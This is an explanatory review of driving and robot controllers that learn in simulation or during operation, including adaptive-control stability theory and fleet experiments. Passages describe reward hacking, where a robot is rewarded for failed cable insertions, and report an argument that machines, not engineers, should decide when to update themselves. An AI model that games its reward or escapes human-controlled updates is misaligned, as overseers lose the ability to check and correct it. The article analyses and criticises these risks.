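Most of the recorded faults lay outside the network. On Monday, when the controller was tried in five cars, its speed setting went to 59 miles per hour at a full stop. The controller was supposed to run only in westbound cars, but noise in the satellite positions of stationary cars caused errors in the direction test. The engineers replaced that test with a comparison against a map, decided by a vote of the last ten readings. On Wednesday the server was offline for about ten minutes, and on Thursday it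 responded slowly or not at all. Jang and colleagues list no problems for Friday.

### What the Nashville measurements can support

Along 4.2 miles of the road, 276 cameras recorded about 600,000 vehicle paths each morning. Jang and colleagues used data from 7 to 9 a.m. on the last three days to compare vehicles close behind a controlled car with vehicles further back. Speeds varied less among the closer vehicles, and their estimated fuel use per second was lower. The researchers could not directly measure how much fuel the test saved, because nobody knows how the same traffic would have flowed without it.

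They also measured how widely the pairs of speed and acceleration were scattered in slower traffic during one hour on Friday, using the determinant of the covariance matrix. It was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. The area of such a cloud of points grows with the square root of the determinant, so it was about 16 per cent smaller for the nearer vehicles.

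This is consistent with the controller smoothing traffic, but other explanations are possible. Average speed was also lower close behind the controlled cars, and a slower car usually burns less fuel per second, even if it burns no less per mile. The controlled cars may also have spent more of their time in the densest traffic, where all vehicles move at different speeds from those further back. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

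Comparisons between whole days are inconclusive. Tuesday is the natural baseline because no controlled cars ran that day, but the weather was bad. The paper also contradicts itself about Friday, when all the cars ran, because its text describes a smaller spread of speeds than on Monday or Tuesday and a caption describes a larger one.

The team's reported gain of about 9 per cent in fuel economy comes from a simulation in which 4 per cent of the vehicles ran the controller. On the real road, controlled cars contributed about 1 per cent of all data points recorded over the week, though their share was higher at busy times. The road test is good evidence that a controller trained in a simple simulator can run on a busy public road under strong limits. It is much weaker evidence of fuel savings, and it provides little evidence about safety because the team measured traffic flow and not crashes.

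### Waymo's training loop

Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver to catch mistakes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes how the company trains and releases its software. One large model is the basis for three systems: a driver that plans the car's path, a simulator that produces traffic and sensor data, and a critic that evaluates the driving. The full-size versions are too large to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo trains smaller networks to reproduce their behaviour, a technique called distillation.

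Reinforcement learning in the simulator forms what Waymo calls the inner loop. An outer loop starts from real trips:

1. The critic searches recordings of driverless trips and flags poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did and adds them to the training data.
3. The changed driver goes through tests in the simulator, and the critic checks that the fix works.
4. Waymo's safety framework assesses whether the new version is free of unreasonable risk.
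5. If it passes, Waymo sends it to the cars.

The outer loop counters drift on a very large scale. Its recordings come from the software's own driving, so they include the states that the software's errors lead to, which recordings of human drivers lack. Waymo says its driverless mileage now far exceeds the mileage people drove to collect data.

The car also has a separate validation layer that verifies each path before the car follows it. The network that plans the path is a generative model, which generates a path much as a language model generates a sentence. To make this check easier, the large model also outputs explicit objects and road features, which ordinary software can test a path against.

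Waymo presents building the three systems on one model as a strength, but it may also be a weakness. If that model misjudges some unusual object, the driver may handle it badly, the simulator may depict it wrongly, and the critic may fail to flag the error. The onboard check seems to have a similar problem, because the same model supplies some of the signals it uses. In Nashville, by contrast, the car's own cruise control did not depend on the learned controller. Real crashes and passenger complaints would still reveal some shared blind spots, but only after the fact.

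The account contains no figures for the training loop itself, such as how many flagged events lead to a fix, how many fixes fail the safety assessment, or how often the onboard layer rejects a path. The rejection rate would be especially useful to an outside engineer. A very low rate could mean either that the driver is excellent or that the check is weak. Waymo reports a far lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers have, but that rate reflects the whole service and is not a measure of the training loop's contribution.

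### Faster simulators and harder traffic

Detailed simulation is slow, and reinforcement learning may need billions of examples, so General Motors has tried removing most of the detail. *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* (Snyder, 2026) describes the company's simulator, Boxworld, which models positions, speeds and traffic rules but not puddles or potholes. It runs at 50,000 times real time, so one second on a graphics processor covers almost 14 hours and 1,000 kilometres of driving, at a plausible average speed of 72 kilometres an hour.

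A controller trained in Boxworld has not been trained on camera images. To transfer its skill, engineers run the simple and the detailed simulator side by side, and the Boxworld controller teaches a student controller that works from sensor data. Snyder calls the method on-policy distillation, which normally means that the student drives while the teacher supplies the right action in each state the student reaches. If that is the case here, the method is similar to DAgger, with a trained network in place of the expert. According to Snyder, 30 minutes of this training achieves as much as 12 hours of reinforcement learning.

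The student can also inherit gaps in the teacher's training. A teacher trained in a simulated world without puddles has not learned to brake on a wet road, so the student has to learn that from other data. General Motors also runs millions of detailed simulations a day and trains on objects that software has deliberately reshaped to be hard to recognise. Snyder reports that this cut near-misses by more than 30 per cent. He presents the approach as research towards cars that need no supervision, and gives no results from public roads.

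NVIDIA's tools keep the detail instead. Its AlpaGym software takes a driving model with 10 billion parameters, already trained by imitation, and trains it further in scenes that other software has reconstructed from real drives. A full set of scenes takes up about 1.5 terabytes, at 1.5 gigabytes per scene, which implies roughly 1,000 scenes. The scenes look realistic because they come from real recordings, but they are probably least reliable far from the recording car's path, where no camera ever was. The small penalty for distance in NVIDIA's sample reward may also help here, since it keeps the controller near that path.

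Reconstructing scenes does not make a reward safer, and with only 1,000 scenes, a controller could learn their peculiarities. NVIDIA advises developers to watch videos of the failures, add reward terms for them, and evaluate the result on scenes kept out of training. Its publication is a set of instructions for developers and does not show how much the training improves driving.

PlusAI focuses more on the other drivers. In an ordinary simulator, they follow fixed rules and soon become predictable. PlusAI instead uses self-play, in which many simulated drivers learn at once, each with its own destination. AlphaZero made the method famous by mastering chess and Go through games against itself. Unlike opponents in those games, drivers can all succeed, and PlusAI found that its simulated drivers began to yield and wait for larger gaps without being programmed to. Engineers then make the traffic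 harder, for instance by having 60 per cent of the drivers change lanes at the same moment. The company says that one graphics processor can simulate millions of miles in an hour, about the same rate as Boxworld.

Simulated drivers that learn only from each other may develop habits that people do not share. A simulated truck could learn to expect others to make room in ways that real motorists would not. PlusAI's recordings of human driving should limit this, but the company publishes no road measurements to show how well. PlusAI supplements the learned controller with a safety layer called Guardrails. The truck's planner proposes several paths, Guardrails removes those that fail collision checks or other basic constraints, and the truck chooses among the rest. This helps only if at least one proposed path is safe, so the truck also needs a fallback for when none is.

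### Whether any fleet learns during a trip

The Nashville team and these four companies do not describe any vehicle that changes its own driving controller during a trip. The Nashville cars ran a fixed controller file. Waymo releases a new version only after its safety assessment, and the training that General Motors, NVIDIA and PlusAI describe takes place in simulators. These reports do not rule out such a fleet elsewhere, because Tesla, Wayve and the Chinese carmakers develop their own systems, which may work differently.

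A car that brakes badly at a junction in the morning will have the same controller in the afternoon, unless the company has installed an update in between. Companies' language can easily suggest that the car learns as it drives. Waymo writes of "continuous learning", which is accurate in the sense that each version of its software draws on the driving of earlier ones.

There are good reasons not to let each car keep learning on the road. Waymo's approval applies to a particular version of the software, so it would not cover a car that had altered its own controller. Learning also needs a reward, and a car in traffic has no simulator to measure how close it came to a crash. If every car in a fleet runs the same version, the company can also pool their records. If a thousand cars each learned separately, it would have to assess a thousand different controllers.

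The drawback of freezing a controller is that it cannot adapt to a situation that lasts for hours. Snyder mentions a power cut in San Francisco that disabled traffic lights and put driverless cars in conditions they had never met. A person who has crossed three junctions without working lights handles the fourth better, but a car with a frozen controller has the same skills at the fourth as at the first. Every other car with the same software has those skills too, so a weakness can appear all over a city at once.

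## Theory: why correcting errors during operation can cause harm

A car that learned from three junctions without working traffic lights might handle the fourth better or worse. A correction that is too strong or too late adds to the error it was meant to remove. This can happen in any feedback loop, including one that does not learn.

Suppose a steering controller removes a fraction g of the car's distance from the lane centre at every step. The next error is then

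e(next) = (1 − g) × e(now)

With g = 0.5, each correction halves the error. With g between 1 and 2, the car overshoots the centre but ends up closer to it than before, and with g above 2 it ends up further away. The loop therefore settles when g is between 0 and 2.

Now suppose the cameras and computer need one extra step, so that the controller corrects the previous error instead of the current one:

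e(next) = e(now) − g × e(previous)

This loop settles only for g between 0 and 1. If g is 1.2 and the starting error is 10 centimetres, the successive errors are 10, −2 and 0.4 without the delay, but 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and 19.1 with it. When the error reaches −2, the car has already crossed the centre, but the controller is still responding to the 10 centimetres it measured earlier. The swings grow by about 10 per cent per step on average.

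A smaller g would keep the delayed loop stable but would correct errors more slowly. Engineers need to know roughly how long the delay is in order to choose g. A large VLA model that goes 0.4 seconds between calculations needs much gentler corrections than the fast inner loop beneath it.

### Controllers that adjust themselves

An adaptive controller uses the error to change its own parameters as well as its next command. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) reports that engineers took up the idea in the 1950s for the autopilots of fast aircraft, because fixed settings worked in only some flight conditions. An X-15 aircraft with an adaptive controller crashed in 1967.

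An early method, the MIT rule, compares the machine's output with that of a reference model, a formula for how the machine should respond. If e is the difference and θ is a parameter of the controller, the rule is

dθ/dt = −k × e × ∂e/∂θ

where k is the learning rate. The last factor is the rate at which the error changes as θ increases, so the rule moves θ in the direction that should shrink the error. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, works on the same principle.

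Consider a motor that moves 2 millimetres per unit of command. The controller multiplies the desired movement r by θ to get the command, so the right value of θ is 0.5. If θ starts at 1 and r is 1 millimetre, the motor moves 1 millimetre too far. With k = 0.1, one step of the rule lowers θ by 0.1 × 1 × 2, to 0.8, and later steps bring it close to 0.5. If r is 3 millimetres, the same rule lowers θ by 0.1 × 3 × 6, to −0.8, which makes the motor move backwards, and the next step overshoots 0.5 by even more.

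The error in θ follows the same equation as the car without delay, with g = k(2r)², which is 0.4 for the short movement and 3.6 for the long one. Later methods divide each step by the squared size of the signal, which keeps g below 2 for any command. Annaswamy and Fradkov write that the MIT rule can also become unstable when the adjustment lags too far behind the measured error. During the 1960s and 1970s, researchers replaced it with rules derived from proofs of stability. By 1980 they had proved that adaptation would remain stable for a wide class of idealised machines.

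### How a small disturbance can ruin a working controller

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested the new rules on a simulated machine slightly more complicated than the proofs assumed. In the designer's model, the output approached twice the command with a time constant of one second. The simulated machine had an extra lag of about 0.13 seconds. Engineers call such omitted behaviour unmodelled dynamics. Every real machine has some, because arms flex and valves take time to open.

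The controller calculated its command as k₁y + k₂r, where y is the measured output and r the desired output, and adapted the gains k₁ and k₂. For the designer's model, the ideal gains are k₁ = −1 and k₂ = 1.5. The researchers held r at 2 and added a small oscillation, with amplitude 0.5, to the measured output. The output appeared to settle, but k₁ kept drifting, and the machine became unstable within ten minutes of simulated time.

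The parameter drifts because the rule multiplies the error by the measured signal and adds up the results over time. The disturbance is present in both, so the product includes the disturbance squared, which is never negative. An oscillation of amplitude a contributes an average of a²/2, which pushes the parameter steadily in one direction. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance. With a disturbance a tenth as large, an instability that took ten minutes would take almost 17 hours, so a test lasting one working shift would miss it.

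In the designer's model, the loop stays stable however strong the negative feedback is. With the extra lag, it becomes unstable once k₁ falls below about −17, for the same reason that the delayed steering controller fails at a gain that works without the delay.

The 1985 journal version by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, under the same title, appeared with a reply by the control theorist Karl Johan Åström, who blamed the constant command. To hold the output at a constant command r, the two gains only need to add up to 0.5. The safe pair, −1 and 1.5, does this, but so does the pair −17 and 17.5. The data fit both pairs equally well, so a small disturbance can push the gains from the first pair to the second.

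The remedy is persistent excitation, which means that the signals vary enough to identify every parameter. If φ is the list of signals the controller learns from, the formal condition is that, for some window length T and some positive number α,

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI over every window of length T

Here I is the identity matrix. The condition rules out any combination of parameter changes that would leave the output unchanged throughout a window. When y and r are constant and equal, raising one gain and lowering the other by the same amount does not change the output, so the condition fails. A car cruising on a straight motorway may produce equally uninformative data for hours.

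Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that a controller can follow its commands accurately without persistent excitation, so good performance does not show that its parameters are right.

Engineers can add variation on purpose, for example by making a car weave slightly to learn its steering response. The variation has to be strong enough to outweigh the disturbances and slow enough not to excite dynamics that the model leaves out. When Rohrs and colleagues varied the command about 2.6 times a second, the machine's response lagged by half a cycle, each correction reinforced the error, and the simulation went unstable within 20 seconds. It stayed stable at half that frequency. Åström cited the rule "don't fit a model to bad data" and suggested switching off adaptation when the signals are uninformative.

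In 1983, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. By 1985 they accepted them where backup controllers or other "safety nets" could guarantee stability. The later view seems fairer, since their simulations show only that a particular family of adaptive rules can fail.

### Bursting and the standard repairs

Some adaptive controllers work well for long periods, then oscillate violently and recover. Engineers call this bursting. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, explains it with a machine whose output follows

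y(next) = θ₀y + a + u

where u is the command. The designer's model omits the constant a. The controller estimates θ₀ and tries to hold the output at y₀. It can succeed with the wrong estimate, θ₀ + a/y₀, because the error in the estimate makes up for the missing constant. But the loop then multiplies any deviation by about −a/y₀ at each step. With y₀ = 1 and the learning settings from Åström's example, the steady state becomes unstable once a exceeds about 0.95.

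Above that value, the estimate drifts upwards while the output looks steady, until the output starts to swing. The swings supply the varied data that the estimator lacked, so the estimate drops back, the output calms down, and the drift starts again. Sensor noise can also cause bursts by making the parameters themselves fluctuate. In Åström's simplest model of this, large excursions are much more common than a bell curve would predict, and strong enough noise makes the variance infinite. The average error over a quiet period would therefore be a poor guide to how large such a machine's errors can get.

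Most fixes restrict the adaptation. A dead zone stops it while the error is below a threshold, so that the controller doesn't learn from noise. As *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) shows, the error is then only guaranteed to shrink to the size of the dead zone. On Neuromeka's station, a dead zone of half a millimetre could be useless because it could exceed the gap around the cable. Engineers also need to know how large the disturbances are to set the threshold.

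Parameter limits keep each parameter between a chosen minimum and maximum. For example, a minimum of −5 would keep k₁ from reaching −17. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) that such limits keep a simple adaptive system bounded for any command, with a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the example from the 1980s. But the designer has to know safe limits in advance, and a worn machine may eventually need a value outside them. The error can also be too large for the job even when it is bounded.

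Leakage pulls each parameter back towards a default value. If a disturbance pushes a parameter by 0.01 per second and leakage removes 1 per cent of its distance from the default per second, the parameter settles 1 unit from the default. Leakage also pulls correct values towards the default, so the controller slowly loses what it has learned whenever the data contain too little information to maintain it.

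Newer methods need less advance knowledge. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Global Practical IOS and Zero Asymptotic Gain* (Karafyllis and Krstic, 2023) combines a dead zone with extra damping and a single adjustable gain. The controller prevents drift and reduces the error to a chosen small level without requiring a known bound on the disturbance. It applies to machines whose equations do not change over time and whose disturbances act through the same channel as the commands. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (Karafyllis, Krstic and Aslanidis, 2024) extends the method to a wider class of machines.

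No method of correcting errors works for every machine. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (2026) considers systems whose deviations grow as an unknown power of their current size. After the controller chooses each command, the proof uses whichever of two parameter values pushes the system further away, when both fit all the measurements so far. A single fixed parameter value can then explain the whole runaway. Few factory machines behave like this, but the result shows that for any learning method, there can be a system whose deviations grow faster than the method can learn to correct them.

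### Why the proofs do not cover large networks

Annaswamy and Fradkov give a stability theorem for machines controlled in discrete steps, which guarantees that all signals stay bounded and the error goes to zero. Its basic form assumes no noise, an exactly known delay, and known limits on how many past values affect the output. It also assumes that the controller can cancel the machine's response without its commands growing for ever, and that the normalised learning rate lies between 0 and 2.

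The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) calls a similar list of assumptions the "ideal case". One of them is that the designer knows whether a larger command raises or lowers the output. If a technician reconnects a motor the wrong way round, every correction enlarges the error. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the guarantees are no longer global when there are unmodelled dynamics. They may then hold only if the machine starts close enough to its intended operating point.

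For a fixed controller, engineers can often calculate how much extra delay the loop would tolerate. The MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* describes finding useful margins of this kind for adaptive systems as a long-standing open problem, and offers a solution for one class of linear machines whose full state can be measured.

Large neural networks also violate the assumption that the output depends linearly on the unknown parameters. The classic proofs add the squared output error to the squared parameter error and show that the total, called a Lyapunov function, never increases. They work because linearity makes the unknown terms cancel. In a network with several layers, parameters multiply each other. The smallest such network has output w₁w₂x. If learning adjusts only w₁, the effective gain of each step is k(w₂x)². If kx² = 0.1, the gain is 0.1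 when w₂ = 1, but 2.5 when w₂ = 5, which is outside the stable range. When learning adjusts both parameters, each one keeps changing the safe learning rate for the other.

Annaswamy and Fradkov report that many proofs for neural network controllers let only the last layer learn, and that very few cover learning in the hidden layers. Reinforcement learning adds another problem because its objective is an average over possible disturbances. Engineers estimate this average from samples, which can leave the conditions for stability partly unchecked. The theorems lend some support to a machine with a large frozen network and a small adaptive part kept within fixed limits, but hardly any to a vision-language-action (VLA) model that retrains all its layers during operation.

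*Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) explains that a model identified while the machine runs under one controller is valid only for a limited range of controllers, so changing the controller based on that model may make the machine unstable. Training methods that limit each update, like the one used for the Nashville cars, reduce this risk at each step, but many small updates can still add up to a large change.

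### What trial and error adds

In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described a dilemma that applies to every machine that learns while it works. Its actions have to control the process and also reveal how the process behaves, so the machine controls poorly if it probes too much and learns too little if it is too cautious. Annaswamy and Fradkov identify this as the problem that machine learning researchers call exploration and exploitation.

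For a road vehicle, even rare experiments add up. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and tries something unusual in 1 per cent of them, or 360 times an hour. If one in 10,000 of these experiments were dangerous, a single car would do something dangerous about once every 28 hours of driving, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would do so about 36 times an hour. Restricting the car to actions already known to be safe would help, and for some machines mathematicians can prove that such restrictions work, but the car would then learn nothing about the excluded actions.

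Value estimates also tend to be least accurate where data are scarce. Suppose ten actions each have a true value of 0, and the machine has tried each once, with a typical random error of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 1.5. After 10,000 trials of each action, the highest estimate would average only 0.015. A machine that picks the action with the highest estimate therefore tends to pick actions it has hardly tried.

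A learner can overvalue a manoeuvre that rarely ends in disaster. Imagine a manoeuvre that earns 1 point each time but leads to a crash costing 10,000 points once in 1,000 uses. On average it loses 9 points per use. Yet after 100 uses, there is about a 90 per cent chance that no crash has occurred, and the manoeuvre looks like a reliable gain. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a learner may treat a rare and very costly event as impossible.

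A machine can also earn its reward without doing the job. If Neuromeka's robot had been learning from its own success signal, the two failed insertions that it registered as successes would have earned full reward, and training would have made the robot more likely to bend the cable. Behdin and colleagues similarly warn that misleading readings from worn sensors can spoil what a machine learns.

New learning can also erase old skills, because different skills share parameters. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a controller has two weights, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. In an old situation, its output is w₁ + w₂ = 2, which is correct. In a new situation, its output is w₁ = 1 but should be 0. Training only on the new situation reduces w₁ to 0, which also lowers the output in the old situation from 2 to 1. Engineers can counter this by mixing old examples into the new training, if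 they have kept the right ones. Skills that a machine seldom practises, such as emergency braking, are probably most at risk.

Sharing what one machine learns with others also spreads its mistakes. If 1,000 cars learn separately and each has a 1 per cent chance of picking up a certain fault, about ten cars will have it. If all the cars instead receive one shared update with the same 1 per cent risk, the average number of faulty cars is still ten, but either all 1,000 have the fault or none do. Pooling data from all the cars may well make the fault less likely.

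Installing the update on a few cars first limits the damage but takes time. If the fault occurs once in 100,000 kilometres and each car drives 300 kilometres a day, ten cars would take about a month to encounter it. The full fleet would encounter it about three times a day.

### The case for machines that never stop learning

A frozen controller avoids these hazards, but the machine around it still changes. For example, a steering controller with g = 1.2 works well on a new car but becomes unstable if a worn linkage or a slower sensor adds one step of delay.

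Behdin and colleagues list four kinds of change that a deployed machine faces. Its own actions alter its surroundings, as when a car that brakes abruptly causes others to follow at a greater distance. Parts wear and seasons change. People change the goal, for example with a new safety rule. Situations arise that its training did not cover. They argue that a machine with limited capacity will never reach a controller that is best in every situation, so the best learner keeps learning as long as it receives a usable reward. They accept exceptions, such as a checkers program that has solved the game.

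One experiment used a simulated pendulum that a motor must swing up and hold upright. In one version, friction in the joint grew over time, as if the joint were rusting. One learner kept updating throughout a run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, a copy of it was frozen and run without further learning. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the learner. On the rusting one they got worse, because they had never learned the stronger pushes they now needed, while the learner stayed close to the best possible performance. The pattern held across 30 runs.

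The pendulum test is good evidence that learning can compensate for steady wear, but weak evidence that the learning is safe. A pendulum that falls loses some reward but can swing up again, so the test included no irreversible mistakes. The learner also used a linear value function, which is far simpler than a deep network. The test didn't compare the learner with a frozen controller trained on a wide range of friction values. NVIDIA trained its gear-assembly robot that way.

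Behdin and colleagues disagree with the objection that fixed controllers are safer because engineers can test them thoroughly. They argue that such controllers either degrade unsafely or need human intervention, which has its own risks. This is a strong argument against never updating a controller, but a much weaker one against regular, tested updates. Behdin and colleagues agree that retraining is also a form of adaptation, but they want the machine to decide when and how to change, so that human knowledge does not limit it. In factories and on roads, that limit is often useful because people know a good deal about what is dangerous there.

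Behdin and colleagues are more cautious in their practical advice than in their thesis. They recommend constant monitoring, a fallback controller, and experiments like those at Lyft, which alternated between the old and new matching methods before adopting the new one everywhere. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Behdin and colleagues also warn that average reward is a misleading measure when failures are irreversible, as most of the failures that matter on a road are.

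Learning during operation therefore seems easier to justify for some machines than for others. A cable-insertion robot could adapt to a new batch of cables with limits on its force and parameters, using a pull test as its reward, and a bad experiment would usually ruin only a cable. A car has no reward as trustworthy, because the serious crashes it most needs to avoid are too rare to learn from. It would also have the least experience to learn from during events like San Francisco's power cut, when learning within hours would be most valuable.

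## Experiments with robots that keep learning while they work

Several developers have let real robots learn while working for hours or days, mostly at the developers' own sites and with people watching. The robots became faster and more reliable. The safety of the learning is much harder to judge, because most of these studies report completed tasks but not collisions, safety stops or broken parts.

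### Sixteen robots that share one controller

AgiBot gave few details of how its robots learned at Longcheer, but it has documented a separate experiment well. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 two-armed robots that shared one VLA model and kept updating it as they worked. Four restocked shelves, a freezer and a cooler with groceries. The other 12 made Gongfu tea, fruit juice and cocktails, or packed shoes into a box, jobs that take three to five minutes. Each attempt started from a reset scene, so the robots seem to have been at a test site, not in a working shop.

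The model had already trained on about 650 hours of recordings, a third of which showed failures. A learning session lasted four hours and added about 60 hours of robot time across the fleet. After each attempt, the robot uploaded its record, which typically reached the training computer within 41 seconds. Half the training examples came from these new records and half from old ones. Every 50 training steps, the computer sent new parameters to the whole fleet, and each robot loaded them before its next attempt. Wang and colleagues do not describe any test of a new version before the robots used it.

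The robots received a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. A single reward after four minutes of tea-making does not show which movements helped, so the method relies on a value estimate. One network scores each one-second chunk of movement by how likely it is to lead to success, with a deduction for delay. A second network predicts the range of scores that recorded movements received in similar situations. Training uses a figure from the upper part of that range as the value of the situation.

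Suppose the robot has just opened the teapot, and seven of ten recorded ways to continue scored 0.1 while three scored 0.9. The average is 0.34, but the 80th percentile, 0.9, better indicates what the robot could achieve if it learned to copy the good continuations. During the live sessions, the method started from the 90th percentile and moved lower when the scores were widely scattered, because a high score is then more likely to be a fluke.

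The controller is then trained towards the rule

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(Q/λ)

where Q is the score of a chunk and λ sets how strongly scores matter. The original probability comes from a frozen copy of the controller that had learned only from demonstrations. With the team's setting of λ = 2, a chunk that scores 0.5 higher than another becomes about 1.28 times as likely relative to it. That is a small shift, but a four-minute task has about 240 such choices. The frozen copy also discourages the controller from drifting into movements that no person ever demonstrated.

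Only the part of the model that generates movements changed during the live sessions, while the larger part that processes images and instructions stayed frozen. This is closer to what stability theory can support than retraining every layer, but the part that changed still has about 300 million parameters. The training also only discourages departures from the original controller, and a high enough score can outweigh that.

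The average score across all eight tasks rose to 0.95, from 0.76 for a reference controller trained only on demonstrations. On the four long tasks, it rose from 0.68 to 0.91. Training on the old recordings with the same method had already raised the long-task score to 0.79 before the live sessions, which was about half of the gain. Long tasks are scored by step, with half a point for a step that needed one retry. A robot making tea that completes five of six steps and fails the last therefore scores 0.83, even though it didn't finish the task.

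An operator could take over when an attempt was going wrong, but Wang and colleagues do not report how often this happened. A rescued attempt that succeeded earned the same reward as one the robot completed alone. The value estimate may therefore be too high for some dangerous situations, because an operator tended to step in when they arose.

The reward also leaves out safety. A robot that runs out of time and one that smashes the teapot both earn 0, so training does not discourage breakage any more than delay. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model execution safety. They do not report the number of collisions, stops or breakages.

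### Days of practice on industrial tasks

Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend* is closer to factory work. The company ran reinforcement learning around the clock on two-armed robots that already had a VLA model trained on demonstrations. The robots explored by making small random changes to their movements. They sent their records to a server, which returned new parameters.

| Task | Robot time | Output per hour | Success rate |
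|---|---|---|---|
| Moving steel bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor | About 5 days | 291 to 412 rings | 60 to 67 per cent of grasps |
| Handing a bottle to a person | About 3 days | Up 85 per cent | 80 to 98 per cent of attempts |
| Lifting a tote with both arms | About 4 days | 122 to 279 totes | 77.6 to 98.9 per cent of attempts |

These are large gains for a few days of practice. For the rings, most of the gain came from speed. A third of the grasps still failed, and the robot then tried again. At the final rate for totes, a robot would still fail about three times an hour, which is a lot if a person has to sort out each failure.

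The company reported that collisions and large forces were routine. The arms give way on contact, but once a joint reaches the end of its travel, the force goes straight into the structure. The robot therefore also measures the force and torque at its wrist. When they pass a threshold, it stops, then replays its recent commands in reverse to pull the arm back.

Reversing is sensible because the arm has just travelled that path, so it was clear a moment ago. A person may have moved into it since, which matters in a task where someone stands in front of the robot to take a bottle. A wrist sensor also cannot detect when the robot's elbow or upper arm hits something. The company presents the reflex mainly as a way to prevent breakage, and showing that it protects people would require separate evidence.

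A force stop also ends the attempt, so the robot loses the reward it might have earned. The stops became rarer over a run. This is one of the more encouraging results in the field, since a robot trained only on demonstrations never learns the consequences of excessive force. However, the company does not report how many stops there were at the start or the end. The robot also loses no more reward for a violent collision than for any other failed attempt.

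#### Speed increases and a drifting arm

To make the robots faster, engineers played back the planned movements at a higher rate. In one run the controller had an average reward of about 0.8 at its original rate of 60 positions per second. At 75 the reward fell to about 0.4, because the hardware and the objects did not speed up with the commands. In the ring task, for example, the arm began to pull back before the gripper had closed. Training restored the reward, and the same drop and recovery followed at 90. Going straight from 60 to 90 produced results so poor that training might not have recovered.

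A robot that learns this way performs worse at first, then improves. The extra failures do little harm at a test station, but on a production line they would affect real products.

Another problem developed more slowly. The network plans two seconds of movement at a time, and the robot carries out the first fifth of a second before switching to a new plan. To avoid a jerk at the switch, the network receives the part of the old plan that the robot will carry out while it calculates the new one. In imitation training, the network had learned to copy this part and continue smoothly from it.

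Reinforcement learning rewarded the movements that the robot carried out, but not how accurately each plan copied its starting piece from the previous plan. The copies slowly became less accurate, and the errors built up from one plan to the next. If every plan moved an arm a tenth of a millimetre too far, five plans a second would move it 15 millimetres in a 30-second attempt. The drift sometimes appeared first in an arm or torso that wasn't used in the task. Eventually the inputs were so unlike the training data that the robot began to oscillate, and training broke down.

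This drift resembles the slow parameter drift in the simulations by Rohrs and colleagues, where the data also did not constrain part of the controller. The success rate was a poor warning sign because a robot can still pick up a ring while its other arm wanders. The engineers stopped the drift by adding a penalty for inaccurate copying. They had not seen this failure described before, which suggests that other teams may find similar failures only by running robots for days.

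The company also found that the same parameters give slightly different results on the robot's computer and on the training server, because the two use different chips and software. Learning was slower when training did not account for this difference. Tests on the server also don't exactly reproduce how the robot behaves.

#### An improvement that was not there

In one run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but learning had contributed nothing to the increase. The robots had used the old, frozen controller in about 10 per cent of attempts, and its reward had risen just as much, so the task must have become easier for some unknown reason.

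Comparing the controller's score with its score on the first day would not have shown this, and could make a useful controller look bad if conditions had become harder. Running both controllers over the same period removes most of the problem, and the company says it measured all its reported gains this way.

The method's precision is limited because the old controller gets only 100 of every 1,000 attempts. If it succeeds in about 70 of those, its measured success rate has a typical error of 4.6 percentage points from chance alone. The comparison would easily show the 21-point gain in tote handling but could miss a three-point loss, so a new controller could be slightly worse than the old one for some time before anyone noticed.

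#### The step to 99.9 per cent

None of the three tasks reached the company's target of 99.9 per cent success. A simulated run climbed to 100 per cent, and a real run has followed the same curve so far, so the company concludes that more robot time will be enough to reach the target.

That is an extrapolation, and the remaining improvement may be harder to achieve than the curve suggests. Going from 98.9 to 99.9 per cent means removing ten of every eleven remaining failures, some of which probably have causes that the simulator leaves out. But the claim is easy to test. If a robot lifted 3,000 totes in a row without a failure, engineers could be about 95 per cent confident that its success rate was at least 99.9 per cent. At 279 totes an hour, this would take less than 11 hours.

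The company also plans for fleets that keep learning at customers' sites. The training would count each correction or rescue by a supervisor as a failure. This seems better than rewarding a rescued attempt as a success, as AgiBot did, but it depends on what supervisors notice, and on Neuromeka's line nobody noticed the two faulty joints until a later inspection. The results so far come from the company's own training runs and tests, so they do not show how such a fleet would behave.

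### Robots that notice a change in themselves

Fleet learning starts when engineers switch it on. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, built a controller that decides for itself when to learn. It uses a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will sense and what reward it will get. The controller compares each prediction for the next 15 steps with what then happens:

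e = (|error at step 1| + … + |error at step 15|) / 15

The robot compares each sensor reading with the world model's prediction and averages the errors. It also compares the predicted reward with the actual reward. If either error moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average, learning starts. The robot keeps operating and uses the new data to correct the world model. The controller practises mostly on sequences that the world model generates, so it needs fewer real attempts. Learning stops when the prediction errors, the reward and several internal training measures have settled.

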